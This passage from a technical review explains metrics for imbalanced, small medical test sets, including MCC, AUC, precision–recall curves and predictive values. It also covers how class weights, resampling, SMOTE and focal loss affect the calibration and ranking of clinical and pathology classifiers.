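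Like precision, macro-F1 depends on prevalence, so it can't be compared between test sets with different mixes of diagnoses. It also weights every diagnosis equally, however few patients have it. In a test with three diagnoses, one of which has five patients, missing one of the five lowers macro-F1 by about 0.04 even if nothing else changes. The F1 score for a single diagnosis is more likely to mislead. Calling every external pleural image malignant gives an F1 of 0.87 for "malignant" but a macro-F1 of 0.43.

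The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the model's answers and the true diagnoses. With TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Unlike F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient includes the true negatives and does not depend on which diagnosis counts as positive. It still varies with prevalence and ignores the difference in harm between a missed cancer and a false alarm. When a model gives every patient the same diagnosis, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which software usually reports as 0. The coefficient is also unstable with few patients. With 5 diseased and 95 healthy patients, a model with 10 false alarms scores 0.44 if it finds four of the diseased patients and 0.32 if it finds three.

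Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient can all favour the wrong model. The ADNEX ovarian cancer model underestimated risk in its external test, so Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities to match the observed frequencies. At the 10% threshold, the correction raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, and all three scores became markedly worse. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed cancer as equally bad, but choosing a 10% threshold implies that missing a cancer is worse.

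### AUC and the precision–recall curve

AUC compares diseased patients with healthy ones in pairs, so apart from random variation it does not change when the disease becomes rarer. Some researchers therefore call it misleading for rare diseases, since a model can have a high AUC while most of the patients it flags are healthy. They recommend the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold and ignores true negatives. A model that guesses has an area under this curve about equal to the prevalence, so an area of 0.50 is poor when half the patients are ill but much better when 10% are.

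McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the area under the precision–recall curve gives more weight to ranking errors at high scores, while AUC weights all ranking errors equally. Take ten diseased and 90 healthy patients, sorted by score. The area under the precision–recall curve is approximately the average, over the diseased patients, of the precision at each one's score. If a healthy patient has the highest score and a diseased patient the second highest, swapping them raises precision at the diseased patient's score from 1/2 to 1, and the average by 0.05. If the lowest-scoring diseased patient is 50th in the list, swapping that patient with a healthy patient in 49th place raises precision from 10/50 to 10/49, and the average by only 0.0004. Either swap corrects the order of one of the 900 pairs of diseased and healthy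 patients, and so raises AUC by about 0.001.

The choice between the AUC and the precision–recall area depends on which errors matter. The precision–recall area suits a test when false alarms have serious consequences and only the highest-scoring patients will be followed up. In screening for a dangerous disease, the patients most at risk of harm are those who have the disease but score low, and their scores barely affect this area. McDermott and colleagues also proved that, when a disease is much rarer in one group of patients than in another, improving a model for the group where the disease is common raises the precision–recall area most. In one simulation, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting models by this area lowered the AUC in the 1% group. Results on real data were mixed, and the effect appeared mainly where the groups differed most in prevalence.

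Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUC, though they add that no particular value makes a model useful. AUC is still imprecise in a small cohort. With five diseased patients, each one belongs to a fifth of the diseased–healthy pairs, so if one scores below every healthy patient, the AUC cannot exceed 0.80. With ten, the limit is 0.90. For a true AUC of 0.90, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is about 0.09 with five diseased patients and about 0.07 with ten. The precision–recall curve does not solve this problem. *Resolving power* notes that it is imprecise in small samples, especially when the classes are very unequal.

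### Prevalence in the study and in the clinic

The positive predictive value for a disease with prevalence φ is

sensitivity × φ / [sensitivity × φ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − φ)].

The table applies this to 1,000 patients and a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Prevalence | Diseased patients found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
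| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

For a positive predictive value of 90% at a prevalence of 5%, the specificity would have to be about 99.5%.

Networks that predict microsatellite instability (MSI) from H&E slides show this effect in pathology. MSI is a sign of faulty DNA repair in a tumour, and it influences treatment. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer* pooled external tests and found a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 71% and an AUC of 0.92. At that sensitivity and specificity, about 44% of positive results are correct if 20% of patients have MSI. *Deep learning identifies microsatellite instability in H&E whole slide images*, an abstract from the company Tempus, estimates that 32% of positive results would be correct in stomach cancer, 15% in prostate cancer and 6% in oesophageal cancer, assuming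 prevalences of 20%, 5% and 2%.

Many small studies are case-control studies, which set in advance how many patients with and without the disease to include. If half the patients have the disease, the positive predictive value calculated from the study's counts applies only to a clinic where half the patients have it.

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the mix in this way, but they can change if the study leaves out difficult patients. One example from outside AI is a blood-analyser test for feline infectious peritonitis, a viral disease of cats. Its developers chose a threshold using 50 samples of body fluid, excluding those with bacterial infection or unclear findings, and reported a specificity of 100%. Lopes, Sampaio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modified Transudates*, applied the same threshold to 176 new samples, including some with bacterial infection. Sensitivity was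 98%, but specificity fell to 88%. Among samples without the virus, the test gave false alarms in 6 of the 19 with bacterial infection and 4 of the 65 others. Choosing the threshold on the first 50 samples may also have inflated the original specificity. At a prevalence of 5%, the positive predictive value is 30% with the new figures, but would be 100% if specificity were 100%.

### Thresholds chosen from a few patients

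Suppose a team wants a sensitivity of 90% and has ten diseased patients. It can set the threshold at the second-lowest of their ten scores, which detects nine of the patients. Over many such samples, the true sensitivity at this threshold would average 82%, and in 95% of samples it would lie between 55% and 97%. These figures hold for any model that gives a continuous score, as long as the ten are a random sample of diseased patients.

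Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this instability in real data in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They combined 100 studies of a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, with 44,503 participants, about 10% of them depressed. The best threshold for the whole dataset was 8, judged by the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and found the best threshold in each. These thresholds ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% were exactly 8. On average, they overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points. With samples of 1,000 people, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 11 and overstated sensitivity by 1.8 points. Using 8 in every sample gave almost no bias.

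AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when the scores shift and the best threshold changes. Lopes and colleagues resampled their 176 cats 3,000 times, and the best threshold ranged from 3.62 to 17.42 while the AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. In *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) suggest also reporting how much sensitivity and specificity change between the tuning and test patients at each fixed threshold.

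MSIntuit, a commercial tool that rules out MSI in colorectal cancer, sets a new threshold at each site. In *Blind validation of MSIntuit, an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*, Saillard, Dubois and colleagues used slides from 30 patients known to have MSI and chose the threshold that missed one of them. They say that 30 slides give a high likelihood of at least 93% sensitivity. But if the 30 are a random sample, the chance is between 63% and 89%, depending on where the threshold falls between the two lowest scores. Sensitivity on the remaining patients was 97% with one scanner and 95% with another, but both tests used the same patients, so they are not independent evidence that the method works. The AUC was 0.87 on both scanners, which doesn't show that at these thresholds the tool ruled out MSI in only 46–47% of patients without it.

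### What a small, imbalanced study should report

Studies should first report how many patients have each diagnosis in the training, tuning and test sets. Image counts are not enough, but López-Córdova and colleagues give only those. Studies should also include the full table of predicted against true diagnoses, so that readers can calculate every single-threshold score and the majority-class baseline.

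A study should report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals and explain how the team chose the threshold, which should ideally be set before testing and for medical reasons. It should also report the AUC with its confidence interval, and calculate the positive and negative predictive values at the prevalence expected in the clinic.

Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a plot of the predicted risks for each diagnosis, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. With ten patients in the rare class, the risk plot can show every patient as a dot, but a calibration curve would be mostly noise. For internal tests, they accept a simpler check of whether the predicted number of cases matches the observed number and whether the predictions are too extreme.

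Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. The weight is t/(1 − t) for a risk threshold t, or 1/9 at 10%. Among 894 women, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 with cancer and 164 of the 460 without it at the 10% threshold, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9)/894 = 0.44. Sending every woman for advanced surgery would give a net benefit of 0.43, and sending none would give 0.

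In the invented test of 10 diseased and 90 healthy patients, the model's decision threshold identified 8 of the diseased patients (sensitivity 80%, 95% interval 49–94%) and correctly classified 81 of the healthy ones (specificity 90%, 95% interval 82–95%). Its accuracy was 89%, while calling every patient healthy would have given 90%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, about 30% of those the model flags would have it.

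## How do class-weighted loss and resampling change what a network learns?

When one diagnosis is rare, ordinary training favours the common one, because errors on a few patients add little to the total loss. Developers usually respond by giving the rare class more influence, either with weights in the loss or by changing how often each class appears in training. Both methods rebalance the classes without adding patients.

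### Imbalance and scarcity

Suppose a cohort has 10 patients with cancer and 50 with benign lesions. The imbalance is the ratio of 1 to 5, and the scarcity is that only 10 patients have cancer. If an image feature such as nuclear size has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the standard error of the estimated difference between the group means is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ is the number of patients with cancer and n₀ the number with benign lesions.

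| Cancers | Benign cases | Ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1:5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 500 | 1:50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10 | 1:1 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 500 | 1:5 | 0.11 |

The size of the smaller group matters most, as it does for the precision of an AUC. In a cohort with 50 benign patients and 10 in the smaller group, adding 450 benign patients makes the imbalance ten times worse but slightly improves the estimate. Discarding 40 benign patients instead removes the imbalance but makes the estimate worse.

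*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) lists other difficulties that the class ratio does not capture, including class overlap, mislabelled examples and rare subtypes within the rare class. If only one of the ten cancers is of an unusual subtype, giving it more weight adds no information about what other cancers of that subtype look like.

### Class-weighted loss

Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each patient is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. A class-weighted loss multiplies each patient's term by a weight that depends on the diagnosis. The most common choice is

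w_c = N / (K × n_c),

where N is the number of patients, K the number of classes and n_c the number of patients in class c. In the example, a cancer has a weight of 60/(2 × 10) = 3 and a benign case 60/(2 × 50) = 0.6, so each class has a total weight of 30. If the network gives a cancer patient a 20% probability of cancer, the loss is 3 × 1.61 = 4.8. If it gives a benign patient the same 20%, the loss is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13.

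These weights are a case of importance weighting, a general method reviewed in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024). Each example's weight is its frequency in the population of interest divided by its frequency in the training data. Here the population of interest is half cancer and half benign, so the weights are 0.5/(10/60) = 3 for cancer and 0.5/(50/60) = 0.6 for benign.

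If 10 of 60 patients have cancer, a network that learns nothing from the images and gives everyone the same probability of cancer has the lowest unweighted loss when that probability is 17%. It therefore calls everyone benign at the usual threshold of 0.5. Weighting the loss so that both classes count equally moves that probability to 50%.

Kimura and Hino note that full importance weights are unstable in small samples. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which improves stability but introduces some bias. With the square root, a cancer would count 2.2 times as much as a benign case instead of five times.

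### Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE

Random oversampling draws from the ten cancers with replacement until there are 50, so each appears five times on average. Random undersampling keeps all ten cancers and discards 40 of the 50 benign patients, which leaves 20 patients for training.

The synthetic minority over-sampling technique (SMOTE) creates new examples of the rare class. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, introduced it because exact copies had an unwanted effect on decision trees. The trees drew small, specific regions around the copied points, which amounts to overfitting. SMOTE picks a rare-class example x, finds its five nearest neighbours in the same class, chooses one of them, x′, at random, and creates

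x_new = x + λ(x′ − x),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If two cancers have the features (2, 6) and (4, 2) and λ is 0.25, the new example is (2.5, 5). Balancing the example cohort takes 40 synthetic cancers, four for each real one.

SMOTE is poorly suited to a cohort of ten cancers. Chawla and colleagues demonstrated it on mammography data with 260 rare examples, where an example's five nearest neighbours are a small part of the class. In a cohort of ten cancers, the five nearest neighbours are more than half of the other nine, so some may be quite different tumours. Every synthetic cancer also lies on a line between two real ones, so none resembles a type of cancer that is missing from the cohort.

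SMOTE also makes the rare class look more uniform than it is. If x and x′ were two random cancers, each with variance σ², the new point would have variance [(1 − λ)² + λ²]σ², which averages two-thirds of σ². Real neighbours are more alike than random pairs when there are few features, so the reduction is smaller. With many features, neighbours are hardly closer than random pairs. Intharah and colleagues cite a study of data with many features in which SMOTE did not change the class averages, reduced the variability and left most classifiers biased towards the common class. In *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, Sakho and Malherbe (2024) proved that SMOTE creates hardly any points near the edge of the rare class's range and that, with default settings, its output approaches plain copying as the number of rare examples grows.

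Averaging the pixels of two slides would only superimpose two images of tissue, so a pathology team would apply SMOTE to features from a foundation model instead. If the team used tile features, a tile's nearest neighbours would often come from the same patient, and many synthetic tiles would blend two parts of one tumour. Any resampling must also come after the data are split. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE get this order wrong.

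### Focal loss

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well, whatever their class. Its formula is

−(1 − p)^γ × ln p,

where p is again the probability of the correct diagnosis and γ is usually 2. A patient with p = 0.9 has the ordinary loss multiplied by 0.01, and a patient with p = 0.1 has it multiplied by 0.81. Under ordinary cross-entropy the second patient's loss is 22 times the first's, and under focal loss it is about 1,770 times.

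The focal loss formula contains no class sizes, so it helps the rare class only if patients in that class are harder to classify. Developers often add class weights for this reason. In a small cohort, the patients with the largest loss may be those whose labels are wrong or disputed, and focal loss gives those patients more influence on training.

Focal loss also distorts predicted probabilities. For a group of patients whose true risk is 17%, the output that minimises the loss with γ = 2 is about 35%.

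### Why weighting and oversampling differ in practice

In the example, the weighted loss over all 60 patients is

(1/60) × [3 × (sum of cancer losses) + 0.6 × (sum of benign losses)].

With 10 cancers and 50 benign cases, the class-weighted loss equals half the average cancer loss plus half the average benign loss. Oversampling draws cancers and benign cases equally often, so its expected loss is the same. If every training step used the whole dataset, the two methods would train the same network.

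In practice, networks learn from small batches. If a batch has eight patients drawn at random from the 60, it has a 21% chance of containing no cancer, and when a cancer does appear, its weight of 3 makes the update jump. With oversampling, only 0.4% of batches lack a cancer. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, derived the variance of the updates for both methods. For one adjustable weight, let g₁ be the slope of the loss for a cancer and g₀ the slope for a benign case. With the proportions of the example, the variances are

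oversampling: 0.5g₁² + 0.5g₀² − m²

weighting: 1.5g₁² + 0.3g₀² − m²,

where m = 0.5g₁ + 0.5g₀ is the average update. Near the end of training the two classes pull in opposite directions with about equal force, so m is close to zero and the variance is 1.8 times as large with weighting. In one of their simulations, the noise pushed a weighted model from the best solution into a worse one, while the resampled model stayed put.

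Their analysis assumes that all members of a group have the same loss, so it leaves out the main drawback of oversampling, repeated exposure. After 20 epochs with five copies of each cancer, the network has trained on each cancer 100 times and each benign case 20 times, which gives it more opportunity to memorise the ten cancers. Augmentation reduces the problem somewhat, although every copy still comes from the same tumour. If software rotates or recolours each copy differently, the network trains on five versions of each cancer per epoch with oversampling, whereas with weighting it trains on one version that counts more heavily.

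Teams also have to decide whether to balance patients or tiles. Suppose the ten cancers have 200 tiles each and the 50 benign cases have 100 each. The ratio of cancer to benign is 1 to 5 for patients but 1 to 2.5 for tiles, so weights based on tile counts would be 1.75 and 0.7 instead of 3 and 0.6. If one large tumour supplied 1,100 of the 2,000 cancer tiles, it would have more influence than the other nine cancers together. Drawing first a class, then a patient and then a tile avoids both problems.

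Undersampling tiles loses far less information than undersampling patients, because tiles from the same patient are similar. A team can keep all 50 benign patients and take fewer tiles from each, instead of discarding 40 patients.

### Why the effect of weights fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 training images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, networks classified more test images as dogs when dogs had more weight. Later the differences faded, until for most class weights the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed.

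The explanation applies to any network that can classify all its training patients correctly. Let m be the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), for the correct diagnosis. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m). Counting a cancer five times as much as a benign case gives

5e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 1.6)),

because ln 5 is 1.6. The weight therefore has the same effect as lowering the cancer's log-odds by 1.6. That matters when the log-odds are around 1. But once a network separates its training data, it can keep reducing the loss by making all its outputs more extreme, and a shift of 1.6 hardly matters when the log-odds are 30.

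Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that the effect of weights on a linear classifier depends on whether a straight boundary can separate the classes. If one can, weights affect how fast training proceeds but not the boundary it approaches, which is the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. If the classes overlap, weights change the final boundary.

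Duplicating cancer cases does not change the widest gap between the classes either, so the effect of random oversampling should fade in the same way. The same is true of SMOTE for a linear classifier on frozen features, because each synthetic case lies between two real ones and can't be nearer to the boundary than both of them. Undersampling can move the boundary, since it removes patients who may have been close to it. Byrd and Lipton found that removing images of one class clearly changed the networks' predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

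Byrd and Lipton also tested three common training methods. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored part of the effect of class weights. The penalty stops the outputs from growing without limit, so a shift of 1.6 still matters, but the size of the effect depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network for each batch, also restored part of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it, because dropout does not limit the size of the outputs.

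Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment and found that the effect of importance weighting disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation restored it only when the training data were balanced. With up to 16 times as many images of one animal as of the other, weighting did not correct the bias, with or without L2 regularisation.

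Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied how class weights affect training before their effect fades. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare ones from each other only at step 183. With weights, it improved on all three distinctions together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, where R is the ratio of class sizes. With weights, it takes at most 1.41 times as long, however large R is, but training eventually reaches the same solution as it does without them.

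### What this means for a cohort with ten cancers

A network with 1,024 features per patient can separate 60 patients whatever their labels, so the effect of class weights should fade if training continues. Most training stops long before that. Byrd and Lipton point out that developers usually train BERT, a language model, for only 3 or 4 epochs on a new task, while models with extreme weights took more than 100 to settle. The effect of a class weight therefore depends on when training stops. Many teams decide when to stop by the score on tuning patients, and in a cohort with ten cancers the tuning set may contain two or three. Those few patients can then change the stopping point, and with it the result of comparing weighted and unweighted training. Fixing the number of epochs and the L2 penalty in advance removes that source of chance.

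Overfitting also harms the rare class more. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analysed linear classifiers with many features. Training pushes every training patient who would have been on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, out to a minimum distance on the correct side. New patients get no such push, so some end up on the wrong side. The rare class loses more accuracy because the boundary lies closer to it. Lyu and colleagues recommend requiring a wider gap on the rare class's side. This changes the boundary that training approaches, so its effect does not fade during training as the effect of class weights does.

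Weights can work well when developers retrain only the last layer of a network, if the features contain little redundancy-free information relative to the number of patients. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case for two classes whose features follow a normal distribution. Weights could equalise the two error rates only if

d < 2n₁,

where d is the number of features and n₁ the number of rare-class patients. The number of common-class patients does not appear, so this is a limit set by scarcity. With ten cancers, d must be below 20. That is not as hopeless as it sounds for 1,024 features, because many are nearly redundant. In two image tasks, two or three combinations of features captured 99% of the variation.

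The weight that equalises the errors is also larger than the class ratio r. It is

r + (r − 1) × d/(2n₁ − d).

In the example, where r is 5, the weight is 5.7 with three features and 9 with ten, and it grows without limit as the number of features, d, approaches 20. The stronger weight helped in the image experiments, but the results were very noisy when there were only 20 training images, with one or two from the rare class.

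### Converting the output back to a risk

A network trained on balanced data gives probabilities for a population in which half the patients have cancer. Bayes' theorem gives the correction. The odds of cancer are the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the image, multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common such an image is among cancers than among benign cases:

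odds of cancer = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Balanced training makes the prior odds 1, so the model's odds are the likelihood ratio alone. In the cohort, the prior odds are n₁/n₀. Therefore

true odds = model odds × n₁/n₀.

An output of 0.5 means model odds of 1, so the true odds are 1 × 10/50 = 0.2 and the risk is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. An output of 0.9 means model odds of 9, true odds of 1.8 and a risk of 64%. If the clinic's prevalence differs from the cohort's, the clinic's odds replace n₁/n₀. At a prevalence of 5%, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a risk of 32%.

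The correction assumes that the two settings differ only in their mix of diagnoses, so that cancers look the same in both, as do benign cases. Kimura and Hino call this target shift. The correction also assumes that the weights had their full effect. If their effect faded during training, the outputs were not fully shifted, and the correction would make the risks too low. The correction is only approximate with SMOTE, because synthetic cancers are distributed differently from real ones, and it does not apply to the distortion from focal loss.

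### Moving the threshold instead

The same calculation shows that a team can often leave the training data unchanged. A balanced model's output of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 17%, so an unweighted model with a threshold of 17% would make the same decisions as a balanced model with a threshold of 0.5, if both had learned the correct probabilities.

The threshold can also reflect how harmful each kind of error is. The 10% threshold for ADNEX, for example, counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the loss is weighted by class size and the threshold stays at 0.5, a missed cancer counts as five times as bad only because the archive happened to hold five benign cases for each cancer.

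With few patients, the two approaches no longer give the same model. The table uses the equations of Stromberg and colleagues to compare them for the example cohort, assuming ten features and group averages four standard deviations apart, so that the best possible rule would misclassify 2.3% of each group. The equations are exact only for large cohorts, and real results with 60 patients would vary widely around these figures.

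| Method | Cancers missed | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| Cancers weighted 5 times | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Cancers weighted 9 times | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Undersampling to 10 and 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| No correction, threshold moved | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Moving the threshold gives the best result because the model learns from all 60 patients equally. Class weights make the model depend more on chance features of the ten cancers. With weights of 3 and 0.6, a weighted average is only as precise as a plain average of about 33 patients. Undersampling leaves only 20 patients. However, the results in the table depend on the team knowing where to put the threshold, which can be estimated only roughly from ten cancers.

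Work on large image collections with many rare classes also suggests that rebalancing mainly affects the final decision rule. Intharah and colleagues cite a method that learns features from the natural mix of classes, then retrains only the last layer on balanced examples. Its developers reported that this worked better than balancing from the start.

Moving the threshold does not change how a model ranks patients, so it does not help if the network has failed to learn what cancer looks like. It can also have little effect on an overfitted network that gives nearly every patient a probability close to 0 or 1. If such a network gives a missed cancer a probability of 0.1%, lowering the threshold from 50% to 17% will not catch it.

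## Does correcting class imbalance improve clinical classifiers?

Correcting class imbalance mostly does not improve models that predict risk from clinical variables such as age and blood pressure. In direct comparisons, rebalancing the training data has barely changed how well these models rank patients, and it has usually made their predicted risks much too high. Researchers who train networks on images report gains more often, but some of them measure the gain on a test set that they have also rebalanced.

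### Ovarian tumours

The odds formula predicts that balanced training multiplies a model's odds by the ratio of common to rare cases. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on patient data in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, which was malignant in 20% of them. They fitted logistic regressions to predict malignancy from the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of papillary structures (small projections) in it. They trained the models on 2,695 women, using the original data and the data after random undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE. They tested every version on the other 674 women, whose mix of diagnoses they left unchanged.

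All versions had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80, but their predicted risks were very different. The calibration intercept is the amount that must be added to all of a model's log-odds to make its average risk correct. It was 0.06 without correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 after rebalancing, so the rebalanced models' risks were far too high. The training data had 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one, and ln 4.2 is 1.44, so the error is about as large as the formula predicts. With an error of this size, a woman with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of about 32%.

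The uncorrected model did as well as the rebalanced models once the researchers lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data. At 0.5, it had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%, while the rebalanced models had sensitivities of 69–75% and specificities of 74–78%. Its balanced accuracy at that threshold was about 10 points lower than theirs, but its plain accuracy was higher, at 82% against about 75%.

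The inflated risks matter if doctors use them to decide on treatment. A predicted risk of 30% from the rebalanced models corresponds to a true risk of about 9%. At thresholds of 30% and above, these models had a negative net benefit, so referring nobody would have been better.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each, with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors and an event in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. Correction did not raise the median AUC in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered the AUC, especially when events were rare, the training set was small and there were many predictors. After rebalancing, the median calibration intercept was −0.7 or lower with 30% events, −2.1 or lower with 10% and −4.5 or lower with 1%. The intercepts expected from the change in class ratio are −0.85, −2.2 and −4.6.

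Re-estimating the intercept on the original training data removed nearly all of this error in every scenario except the one closest to a small cohort, which had 2,500 patients, 1% events and 24 predictors. In that scenario, undersampling left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge because the predictors could separate the two groups perfectly. SMOTE also made the predictions too extreme, and re-estimating the intercept does not correct this second error.

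### Other types of model

Models more flexible than logistic regression might respond differently to class imbalance correction. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) compared logistic regression and tree-based models in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. Models trained on artificially balanced data were very poorly calibrated. Correcting their outputs for the artificial class mix generally improved calibration and left the AUC unchanged.

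In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024), Carriero, Luijken and colleagues tested six algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees. They trained each without correction and with four kinds of resampling, in 18 simulated scenarios with events in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients. The training sets were half, equal to or twice the minimum size calculated for each scenario. In every scenario, the uncorrected models were calibrated as well as or better than the rebalanced ones. Rebalanced models overestimated risk, and recalibration did not always fix this.

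These training sets were still larger than most small pathology cohorts. When 20% of patients have the event, the formula for overall risk alone requires 246 patients, so even the half-size training sets had at least 123.

### The Brier score and ten clinical datasets

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others:

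Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)².

Lower is better. A cancer patient with a predicted risk of 70% adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum, and a healthy patient with the same prediction adds 0.7² = 0.49. In a group of patients who all have a true risk r and a predicted risk p, the expected score is

r(1 − r) + (p − r)².

The first term is uncertainty that no prediction can remove, and the second is the calibration error. In the cohort of 10 cancers and 50 benign lesions, a model that gives everyone a 17% risk has a Brier score of 0.14 and one that gives everyone a 50% risk has a Brier score of 0.25, although both have an AUC of 0.5.

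Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study that argued for undersampling using Brier scores averaged over only the patients with the disease. Raising everyone's predicted risk improves this score, because the diseased patients' predictions move closer to 1.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used the score to compare models on ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients. The tasks included predicting diabetes, coronary artery disease and death from sepsis, and the outcome occurred in 1.9% to 34.9% of cases. The researchers invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the mix of classes in the training data. They compared the original data with data balanced 1:1 by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

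The median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. The table shows the results for one of the models, a boosted-tree classifier for undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the 45,431 participants had.

| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
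| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 |
| Oversampling | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 |
| Undersampling | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 |

A model that gave everyone a 4% risk would score about 0.04. The oversampled and undersampled models scored about four times worse, although they ranked people as well as the original model did. Their intercepts are again close to the log of the class ratio, ln(96/4) = 3.18.

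Rebalancing improved the AUC noticeably in only one case. For predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. That dataset had 3.7 million measurements, so undersampling still left a very large training set. Andersen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to extremely small, highly imbalanced datasets, and they did not test milder ratios such as 1 to 4.

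### Tree ensembles, and why the odds correction fails after SMOTE

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a less one-sided result with random forests and boosted trees. The five public datasets had 768 to 8,000 cases, with between 1.9 and 70 common cases for each rare one. Liu measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between mean predicted risk and observed frequency across ten bins of predicted risk, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The table gives averages over all datasets and both types of model.

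| Method | ECE | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |

A team that looked only at F1 would have chosen undersampling, which had the highest F1 but the lowest AUC and by far the worst calibration. SMOTE raised the AUC by 0.017 and harmed calibration only slightly, and Liu concludes that the gain usually justifies the harm. For the boosted trees, the expected calibration error rose steadily with the amount of SMOTE, from 0.082 with none to 0.089 with full balance, so partial rebalancing did less harm than full rebalancing.

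The recalibration in the last row is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the observed outcomes in held-out cases. It greatly improved calibration, but it used 30% of the training data and the gain in AUC disappeared. The comparison lacks an uncorrected model with the same recalibration, so it cannot show whether SMOTE added anything.

Liu also tried the odds correction, which needs no held-out cases. Earlier research had shown that it works for undersampling. After SMOTE, it did not improve the boosted trees' ECE, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, a recalibration method that can fit any rising curve, reduced the ECE to 0.026.

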